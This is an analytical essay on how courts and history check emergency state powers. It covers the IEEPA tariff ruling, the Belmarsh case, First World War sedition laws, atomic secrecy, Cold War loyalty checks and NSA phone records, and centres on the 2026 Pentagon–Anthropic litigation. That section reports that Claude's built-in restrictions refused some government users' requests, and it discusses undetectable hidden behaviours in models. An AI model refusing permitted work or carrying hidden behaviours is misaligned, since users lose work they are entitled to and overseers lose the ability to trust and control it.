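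Using the emergency law against American developers would be easier to challenge. If a president declared Chinese AI an emergency and required every American company to get a licence before training a large model, he would have to show that a foreign country or citizen had an interest in the property involved. Foreign investors own shares in many AI companies, so he might have an argument, but at least three justices would probably want clearer wording from Congress before letting him license an entire industry.

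The Court did not decide whether trade deficits, which had lasted for decades, were an "unusual and extraordinary" threat. It ruled only on what Trump could do under his declarations. A declaration about Chinese AI would probably get the same treatment.

### The European test and the Belmarsh case

Under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, judges must examine both the emergency and the response. A government may derogate from (temporarily suspend) some of its obligations only in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation "strictly" requires. It must inform the Council of Europe of its measures and its reasons. It can never suspend the bans on torture and slavery.

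In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights described a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. Eight years later, the European Commission of Human Rights examined the Greek colonels' claim that communist unrest had forced them to suspend rights after their coup. The Commission asked whether the danger was actual or imminent and whether ordinary measures would have been enough, and it took the unusual step of rejecting the claim. Since then the European Court has given governments wide latitude to judge whether an emergency exists, because it considers them closer to events.

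The best-known test of "strictly required" came from Britain. After the September 11 attacks, Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism but could not deport them, for example because they might face torture at home. Britain derogated from the right to liberty to allow this. Several of the detainees, most of them held in Belmarsh prison in London, challenged the law.

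In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for them by 8 to 1. Every judge except Lord Hoffmann accepted that there was an emergency, some with doubts. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, considered this a largely political question on which the views of ministers and Parliament deserved great weight. Lord Hoffmann thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation, and that the greater threat came "from laws such as these".

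Bingham gave ministers much less room on the measure itself. He asked whether the aim was important enough to justify limiting a basic right, whether the detentions served that aim, and whether they went further than necessary. The government admitted that some British citizens posed a similar threat, yet the law did not let it detain them. If it could contain those people by other means, it had not shown why foreigners had to stay in prison. The law also let a detainee leave for any country that would take him, and one had gone to France. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it believed the men were so dangerous, because they could continue their activities from abroad.

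Bingham could do this without secret intelligence because he compared the measure with the government's own account of the danger and found that they did not match. Similarly, if a government said that an AI capability was too dangerous for one company to offer, a judge could ask why its competitors were still allowed to sell it.

The ruling did not free the detainees, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. They stayed in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the law with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts and applied to British citizens as well. A government that loses because it has treated two groups unequally can fix the problem by restricting both. In 2009 the European Court agreed with the Lords on the emergency and on the detentions.

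A rival's lead in AI would probably not meet the test for an emergency in Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, since it is neither a crisis in the life of the community nor, on present evidence, imminent. An AI-enabled attack that shut down hospitals and power grids for weeks might meet it. Even without derogating from the Convention, a government can limit privacy where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for national security. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications lacked adequate safeguards, but it did not forbid the practice. A government that wanted to analyse intercepted messages with AI would therefore have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and might never have to claim an emergency.

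### Whether war changes the rulings

Famous cases are a poor sample because people remember the extreme ones. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) examined all of the more than 3,000 civil rights and liberties cases that the US Supreme Court decided over six decades from 1941. It compared wartime cases with peacetime cases that were similar in other respects, such as the justices' political leanings and the lower court's decision.

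Epstein and colleagues found that in wartime the US Supreme Court was about ten percentage points less likely to rule for the person claiming a right. The drop appeared only in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals. They found no evidence of an effect in cases about the war itself.

One theory is that Supreme Court justices treat war cases differently from others, checking whether Congress and the president have both approved the measure instead of weighing liberty against security, which they feel poorly equipped to do. Youngstown fits this theory. So does Korematsu, because Congress had made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders.

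The finding about war cases is weaker because there were far fewer of them, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The study also counts wins and losses without weighing their importance, so a case about the internment counts the same as a minor dispute over a search. Rivalry over AI is not a war, although some measures may reach court during one. If the explanation is right, opponents of an AI security measure have their best chance in court when Congress has not authorised it, and a poor chance when it has.

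### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised nearly all of these questions. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but its terms for military users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon worked under those terms, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 made it one of the four frontier AI companies with large contracts.

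That autumn, in talks about a new military platform for AI, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets on its own. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law was too weak. (He also had a broader view about what democracies should refuse to do, whatever the threat.)

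The Pentagon held that Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put the clause into every AI contract. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a part in operational decisions.

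Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or declare it essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred any company doing business with the military from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a risk under two laws, and challenges under each law go to a different court.

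| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same, plus extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the company | Not required by the statute | Required first, unless security is urgent |
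| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws contain a necessity test similar to the European one, so a judge had a basis for examining Hegseth's reasons.

### The ruling in California

Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on nearly every claim in August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's evidence consisted of a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael attributed the company's growing "risk level" partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael was also negotiating the contract, and under the department's own rules the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed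 the risk.

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe it. The Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for two years without recording any concern about its supply chain. In another filing, its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, accepting the clause would not have protected the company.

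She then tested the claim of danger against the evidence. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The government dropped this claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. But the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

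The government was describing a real problem, because testing cannot find every hidden behaviour in a large model. But every large model has this problem, and the government gave no reason except distrust for singling out Anthropic.

Lin also found no sign that anyone had considered milder steps, such as buying from another supplier. Hegseth had only asserted that no milder step was available. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with the company. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

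In Lin's view, the government's conduct did not match its fears. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. Lin's reasoning resembles Bingham's, and it is persuasive against the claim that Anthropic might become a saboteur. It is weaker against the worry that the military was coming to depend on a supplier it could not fully command, because an official with that worry might well call the product essential and the supplier a risk at almost the same time.

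Anthropic argued, based on Youngstown, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown that he lacked any constitutional power to do so, but she blocked agencies from carrying out the order for other reasons.

### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, by contrast refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military technology during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic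 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September, Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk the law covers. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

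The two courts read these incidents differently. Lin linked the refusals she examined to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of Claude's ordinary commercial version, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Katsas could accept all of that and still think a commander should not have to wait for a chief executive's confirmation.

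The decision depends mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read it as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad motives, so it considered what Anthropic does and not why. Kappler (2026), in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, objects on behalf of a technology industry association that this turns a law against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

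The best argument for the majority, which does not depend on the dictionary, is that a supplier's ability to withhold or put conditions on critical technology can endanger an operation even if nobody intends sabotage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this argument. It comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Katsas made a similar point about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He did not deny that AI in war has dangers of its own, but wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

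Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as describing deliberate subversion by deception. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). As Kappler notes, she also pointed out that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a security risk by that fact alone.

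Her objection is hard to answer, because nearly every software licence limits use in some way. The majority would have to reply that the Pentagon's judgement about which limits are unreasonable keeps the power in check, which amounts to trusting the official who uses that power.

On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI. This partly conflicts with Lin's ruling, but the courts were also reviewing different measures. A refused contract term is a good explanation for excluding Claude from military systems, but it does not explain a ban on selling Claude to a defence contractor's accounting department, which only Lin had to rule on.

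The courts also disagreed about urgency. Katsas accepted that the department could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections promptly afterwards. Lin found nothing urgent enough to justify skipping a warning. She relied on an August decision by the D.C. Circuit itself, although different judges may have sat in that case. It held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labelling it a Chinese military company. The six-month phase-out also suggests that officials did not expect Claude to fail them immediately, although a military can need time to replace even a product it distrusts.

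### The request for a rehearing

Both rulings remained in force in the autumn. The Washington decision allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The California decision bars the Pentagon from enforcing the wider boycott, and other agencies may use Claude. Neither court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act would have let Hegseth compel Anthropic to remove its restrictions, because he never carried out that threat.

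On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the warning Congress required (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

As of 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. If the court agrees, it will ordinarily set aside the September judgment while it rehears the case.

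## Past emergencies that widened state power

Judges usually have to rule on an emergency measure while officials still call the danger urgent, and the evidence they need may stay secret for decades, as it did in Fred Korematsu's case. Most of that evidence is now public for older emergencies, so historians can compare what a government feared with what its enemies were doing, and work out which new powers helped, whom they harmed and which the state kept.

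### Spies and pacifists, 1914 to 1918

When war broke out in August 1914, much of the British public believed that German spies were everywhere. Newspapers looked for them among the roughly 50,000 people of German origin in the country, and anti-German riots followed in October. According to 1914-1918-online's *Spy Fever 1914* (2019), none of the cases investigated in this early panic proved true.

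Germany did send spies, however. In *World War I*, a short history for the British security service MI5, Andrew counts at least 120 during the war. MI5 caught 65, and there is no convincing evidence that any of the others sent back significant intelligence. In 1918 it caught none, partly because better security and the execution of some captured spies had made it hard for Germany to recruit more. By then MI5 was paying more attention to subversion, and it wrongly suspected German and communist agents of inflaming strikes.

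Parliament passed the Defence of the Realm Act three days after Britain entered the First World War, with no meaningful debate. The act let ministers make regulations for public safety and defence without asking Parliament again. By the end of the war they had made about 260, on subjects from espionage to horse racing. Regulation 14B, added in June 1915, let the home secretary detain anyone of "hostile origin or association" indefinitely without trial, including people born in Britain. The House of Lords upheld the regulation, with one judge dissenting.

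Regulation 27 made it a crime to spread reports likely to cause disaffection or discourage recruits. Nobody knows exactly how many people the government prosecuted under it. Bone (1994), in *Beyond the Rule of Law*, found no adequate official breakdown, and the home secretary could not tell Parliament how many people were in prison under the regulations (Hansard, 1919). A civil liberties group's incomplete list includes about 70 people charged under Regulation 27 in the first nine months of 1916, roughly two-thirds of them over antiwar literature. Most of those convicted paid fines of £10 to £50, and sixteen went to prison for one to six months. In an earlier case, a lodging-house keeper was fined £5 for telling two officers' wives that the Kaiser was a "better man" than the King.

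Police records from Glamorgan, a Welsh mining county, show that up to the end of 1916 the authorities approved 49 of the 64 prosecutions that the local police recommended, and 42 ended in convictions. In the next eleven months they approved two out of 40. Approvals fell because officials had concluded that trials gave pacifists publicity, not because they had become more tolerant of dissent. They increasingly seized pamphlets without a trial instead. Keil (2024), in *A Very British Dictatorship*, adds that the police often stood by while "patriotic" crowds broke up antiwar meetings.

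The government used these powers most heavily in Ireland. In England, Scotland and Wales, it detained around 160 people for "hostile association" during the whole war. After the Easter Rising of 1916, the army arrested some 2,000 people in Ireland under the same regulation and sent most of them to a prison camp in Wales.

The United States had more reason than Britain to fear sabotage. In 1916, before the country entered the war, German agents blew up an arms dump in New Jersey and killed seven people. Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917 but refused President Woodrow Wilson's request for power to censor the press. Besides punishing spying, the act set prison terms of up to 20 years for attempts to cause disloyalty in the armed forces or obstruct recruitment. In 1918 the Sedition Act extended it to "abusive language" about the government, the flag or military uniforms.

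Federal prosecutors brought more than 2,000 cases under the Espionage Act and won at least 1,055 convictions, according to Strassfeld's *Espionage Act (1917) and Sedition Act (1918)*. They convicted no one of spying or sabotage under the act during the First World War. They mostly pursued socialists and members of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. Eugene Debs, a frequent Socialist candidate for president, was sentenced to ten years in prison for an antiwar speech. The producer of a film about the American Revolution received the same sentence because the film showed British soldiers committing atrocities, and Britain was now an ally.

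Enforcement varied too much by district to have matched the danger. Massachusetts, with more than three million people, had five prosecutions, while North Dakota, with less than a sixth of that population, had 103. Nearly half of all cases came from 13 of the 87 federal districts, mostly in the West, where the radical union was strongest. The government could reasonably worry about speeches that urged conscripts to refuse service, but judges often let juries convict because of a speech's "bad tendency", even when no soldier or potential recruit had heard it.

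Britain's wartime act applied only "during the continuance of the present war". Ten days after the Armistice, Parliament passed a law under which the war legally continued until the government declared it over, so the powers lasted into 1920. The Emergency Powers Act then replaced them with permanent powers to deal with major strikes, but ministers had to proclaim an emergency to use them and return to Parliament regularly to extend it. After the general strike of 1926, the home secretary reported 2,228 convictions under the act's regulations (Hansard, 1927).

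Congress repealed the Sedition Act within a few years, and President Warren Harding released Debs in 1921. The rest of the Espionage Act is still law, in amended form. Its rules on defence secrets caused little controversy in 1917, but prosecutors now also use them against people accused of leaking to journalists. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the former FBI director James Comey under the act over a leak ten years earlier, which his lawyers say he did not commit (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*, 2026). Later that month they charged a government contractor over classified reports that appeared in an online publication, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026).

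### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that they could split the uranium atom. Refugee scientists in the United States feared that Adolf Hitler would get a bomb first, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German work shrank to small-scale research. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were, but the Americans continued their project. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter.

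The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The Roosevelt administration hid the money in the military budget. It told House leaders about the bomb only in February 1944, when huge plants were already under construction, and told a few senators that June. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about the plants in 1943. The secretary of war persuaded him to stop, and Truman received a full explanation only after he became president in April 1945. Congress was supposed to control military spending, but nearly all its members voted for the project's money without knowing its purpose.

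The bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Within the United States, the army evicted farming families to make room for its plants and did not warn people in New Mexico about fallout from the first test. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In April 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents about human experiments stay secret for reasons unrelated to a foreign enemy, namely that they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

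Congress was debating who should control atomic energy when news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, and legislators tightened the bill's secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission instead of the army. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power.

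Normally an official has to decide that a document is secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, until the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Lawyers call this "born secret". On its face, the rule covered a private physicist who worked out a weapon design at home from published papers. The act did correct the wartime practice of telling Congress little, by setting up a joint congressional committee and requiring the commission to keep it informed.

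The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against the most important rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed designs, and Theodore Hall and others also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Secrecy probably did help hide the project from Germany and Japan, and without it the Soviet Union might have succeeded even sooner.

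Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 but kept the born-secret rule, which is still in force. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

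### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them cite the same differences. AI is software, which is harder to track than uranium, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also lacks a shared view of its danger like the one that formed around nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly as a warning about what fails.

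The born-secret rule would work badly for AI. In 1946 most people who knew how to make a bomb had worked for the American government or its allies, and the new law gave the commission ownership of the essential material. Knowledge about AI is spread across companies and universities in many countries. Researchers have published much of it, and anyone can download capable models. A law that made every new training method secret from conception would apply to students and start-ups, and would face a serious First Amendment challenge. It also could not take back what China already has.

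Selling AI to the public makes total secrecy impractical. A company has to tell customers what its product can do, and outsiders can test it, as they never could with a plutonium bomb. But companies already treat model weights and their best training methods as trade secrets, and they can keep a model for internal use. The government could add official secrecy through classified contracts, without a new Atomic Energy Act. These contracts might cover one dangerous capability, or a military version of a model that is also sold to the public.

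The Manhattan Project needed money from Congress, so officials eventually had to tell at least a few legislators about it. AI is more worrying in this respect, because investors and customers now pay for most of its development. A president who reached a secret understanding with a developer might not need an appropriation, so Congress would have less chance of noticing.

The wartime leaks are also relevant to AI. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He rejects plans to postpone most safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because a developer could not count on having a long lead. The distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September 2026 support his point, since they relied mainly on access to products already on sale and did not need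 a spy inside a laboratory.

### Loyalty checks in the early Cold War

Truman ordered loyalty investigations of federal employees in March 1947. The United States was not at war with the Soviet Union, but relations were deteriorating quickly. Two defectors had described Soviet spy networks in 1945: Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, and Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for Soviet intelligence. Republicans had also just won control of Congress after accusing Truman's party of being soft on communism. Of the older cases, this one most resembles the present rivalry with China.

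Soviet espionage in the United States was real. From 1943, US Army codebreakers worked on Soviet intelligence telegrams in a project later called Venona, eventually reading parts of about 3,000 messages. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr count 349 people in the United States who had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence. Critics dispute some of the identifications, because a code name in a telegram does not prove that the person knowingly helped. But the messages helped expose Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, and they support the view that several senior officials had passed information to Moscow.

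Much of this spying had stopped before Truman ordered the loyalty programme in 1947. After Bentley defected in November 1945, Moscow told its officers to break off contact with many of their American sources. The networks in Washington had therefore suffered their worst damage more than a year before the order. Officials could not be sure of that at the time, and they had good reason to expect Moscow to rebuild the networks.

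Truman's 1947 loyalty order covered every civilian employee in the executive branch, including postal workers with no access to secrets. The FBI checked each name against its files and investigated anyone with a suspicious entry. A loyalty board could then recommend dismissal if it found "reasonable grounds" to believe the person was disloyal. Membership of an organisation on the attorney general's list of subversive groups, or even sympathetic association with one, counted as evidence. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty.

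Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the federal employment service, lost her job because unnamed informants told the FBI that she was a communist. She denied it under oath. The informants had not given sworn statements, and the head of the review board admitted he didn't know who they were. An appeals court upheld her dismissal by 2 votes to 1. The Supreme Court split 4 to 4 in 1951, which left the ruling in place.

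By a common estimate, checks on some five million people led to about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations by 1956. Many others presumably avoided political groups or controversial books to protect their jobs, but nobody can count them. President Dwight Eisenhower widened the grounds for dismissal in 1953 to include "sexual perversion", and the government drove out thousands of gay and lesbian employees. Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail them, although much of their vulnerability came from the threat of dismissal.

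The programme doesn't seem to have caught any spies. Seth Richardson, who chaired the review board, told a Senate committee in 1950 that the investigations had not uncovered a single case of espionage. Its defenders could answer that it was supposed to keep communists out of government, and it may have deterred Soviet sympathisers from applying for jobs, which its records would not show. But the known successes in catching spies came from defectors, codebreakers and detectives following particular leads. Later vetting also missed people who spied for money, such as Aldrich Ames, who sold the CIA's secrets to Moscow for nine years from 1985.

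The government kept Venona secret until 1995, long after Moscow had learned about it from its own agents. Americans argued for decades about who had been guilty without seeing some of the best evidence. Unlike in the missile gap, the secret evidence would have supported some of the alarming claims, but it would also have shown how little connection many of the accused had with spying.

In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled that a law allowing summary dismissal on security grounds applied only to jobs that affected national security. The government ended its general ban on gay employees in 1975. It still investigates people before giving them access to secrets, which is the part of the system with the clearest purpose. Staff at an AI laboratory who can copy model weights are in a similar position to people with access to secrets, and vetting them is easier to defend than suspecting every Chinese-born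 employee.

### Telephone records after September 2001

After the September 11 attacks, American officials feared a second wave of attacks by terrorists already living in the country. Investigators never found the large hidden network that many had expected, but an al-Qaeda recruit tried to blow up a flight to Miami in December 2001, and a recruit of an al-Qaeda affiliate tried to blow up a flight to Detroit in 2009. The official commission on the September 11 attacks found that agencies had failed to share and follow up on what they knew. The CIA, for example, had known that two of the future hijackers were probably in the United States but did not tell the FBI in time.

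In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. From 2006 the agency relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that nearly everyone's records were relevant, because analysts might later need to search them for a suspect's contacts.

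An analyst could start from a suspicious phone number and look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts, one starting number could lead to a million others. In 2012 analysts started from fewer than 300 numbers, but these searches required them to hold the whole country's phone records.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the Guardian published a court order to the phone company Verizon that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Three months earlier, the director of national intelligence had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. After the leak, officials said that NSA surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. Under questioning, they conceded that the telephone records had been decisive in very few of them.

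The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, examined the results of the telephone records programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

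The government had also argued that the programme could have caught one of the September 11 hijackers, who called a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA was already monitoring that house and could have traced the call without collecting everyone else's phone records.

Three of the board's five members concluded that the programme was illegal and should end. The two who disagreed compared it to insurance, arguing that a tool can be worth having even if it has not yet stopped an attack, especially when a search can quickly show that a foreign plot has no American contacts. The comparison is fair for a rare disaster, but only if the programme would help when one threatened, and after seven years of searches the government could not show that it would have.

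Almost everyone who used a telephone in the United States lost some privacy, and most of them never noticed. There was little evidence that officials had used the records against political opponents. The board worried that a later government might misuse them, and that activists and journalists' sources might stop making calls.

A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. Within weeks, Congress voted to end the practice. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could request the contacts of a particular suspect. Even this narrower system cost about $100 million over four years and produced only one significant investigation. The NSA shut it down in 2019 after technical faults gave the agency records it had no right to have, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

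Other surveillance powers survived. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the messages of targeted foreigners abroad from American companies. The same board found in July 2014 that this programme had proved valuable and that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it. Congress has renewed it several times. But the programme also collects Americans' messages with those foreigners, and the FBI has repeatedly searched them improperly.

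### Britain's identity cards

Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in September 1939. The government expected bombing, mass evacuation and food shortages, all of which happened. It registered about 46 million people and used the register mainly to organise conscription and rationing. People had to show their card when a police officer asked, or take it to a police station within two days.

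Britain's wartime identity cards outlasted the war by nearly seven years. Ministers set up the national register for three purposes, and by 1950 officials were using it for 39. The police routinely asked motorists for their cards. One motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused in December 1950, saying he was a Liberal and against "this sort of thing". The High Court upheld his conviction but criticised the police. Lord Goddard, the lord chief justice, said that using wartime laws in this way after the war turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers and made them resent the police.

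A Conservative government that had promised fewer controls came to power in Britain in October 1951 and abolished wartime identity cards the following February, expecting to save about £500,000 a year. Food rationing continued until 1954, but it could operate with ration books alone. Some officials wanted to keep the identity cards, but no department's main work depended on them.

The identity cards were also politically vulnerable because every voter carried one. Even people who had never met a pacifist or an Irish republican knew the nuisance of searching their pockets for a card. Most AI measures fall on companies, foreign buyers or researchers, so they are less visible and ordinary voters have less reason to demand their end.

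The government kept part of the system, using the register's numbers for the new National Health Service. Tony Blair's government brought back identity cards by law in 2006, partly to counter terrorism, but a new coalition abolished them in 2010 before most people had received one.

### Useful powers and fearful ones

| Emergency | Measures that helped against the danger | Measures with little known security value |
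|---|---|---|
| First World War | Catching spies and protecting sensitive sites | Prosecuting casual remarks and most antiwar speech |
| Atomic bomb | Guarding weapon designs and materials, with serious leaks | Hiding medical experiments |
| Early Cold War | Codebreaking, defectors, vetting people with access to secrets | Loyalty checks on the whole civil service |
| After 2001 | Surveillance of chosen foreign targets | Bulk collection of telephone records |
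| British identity cards | Conscription and rationing | Routine police checks in peacetime |

The danger was real in every wartime or Cold War case, though often smaller than or different from what people feared. German agents blew up an arms dump, and Soviet agents stole atomic bomb secrets. Those threats did not make convicting socialists or dismissing Dorothy Bailey any more useful. If Chinese companies and spies are taking American AI secrets, that supports protecting those secrets better, but it has little bearing on whether the government should monitor the public or stop people from criticising AI companies.

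Many of the useful measures began with a specific lead, such as a defector's testimony or a decoded telegram. The less useful ones, including the army's internment of Japanese Americans, tended to target whole categories of people, such as those of German origin, socialists, federal employees or everyone with a telephone. But covering everyone can work when a measure's purpose requires it, as with rationing.

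An agency that grows partly out of fear can also do useful work. Spy fever helped MI5 grow almost fiftyfold during the First World War, to 844 staff. The larger agency caught real spies, but it also searched for imaginary subversives behind strikes. The government might have caught fewer spies if it had waited for a perfectly accurate estimate of the German threat.

### The limits of chosen examples

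These emergencies are famous partly because something went wrong in them. Abuses lead to court cases, official inquiries and books, while a power that a government used sensibly and then dropped may leave little record. This section includes the identity cards because they ended, so they cannot show how often emergency powers end. Comparisons across many countries and laws are a better guide.

Even in a single case, nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure. Guards and secrecy may have prevented attacks or thefts that left no record, and intelligence agencies sometimes keep their successes secret for good reasons. The review board's findings on telephone records are unusually strong evidence because its members could see classified files. No comparable body examined the wartime prosecutions or the loyalty checks while they were under way.

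The examples also come from two countries that won both world wars and remained democracies. Studying governments that underestimated a rival might lead to different conclusions. France in 1940 is an obvious case, although its defeat had more to do with military strategy than with a lack of emergency powers.

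## Why emergency powers outlast emergencies, and what ends them

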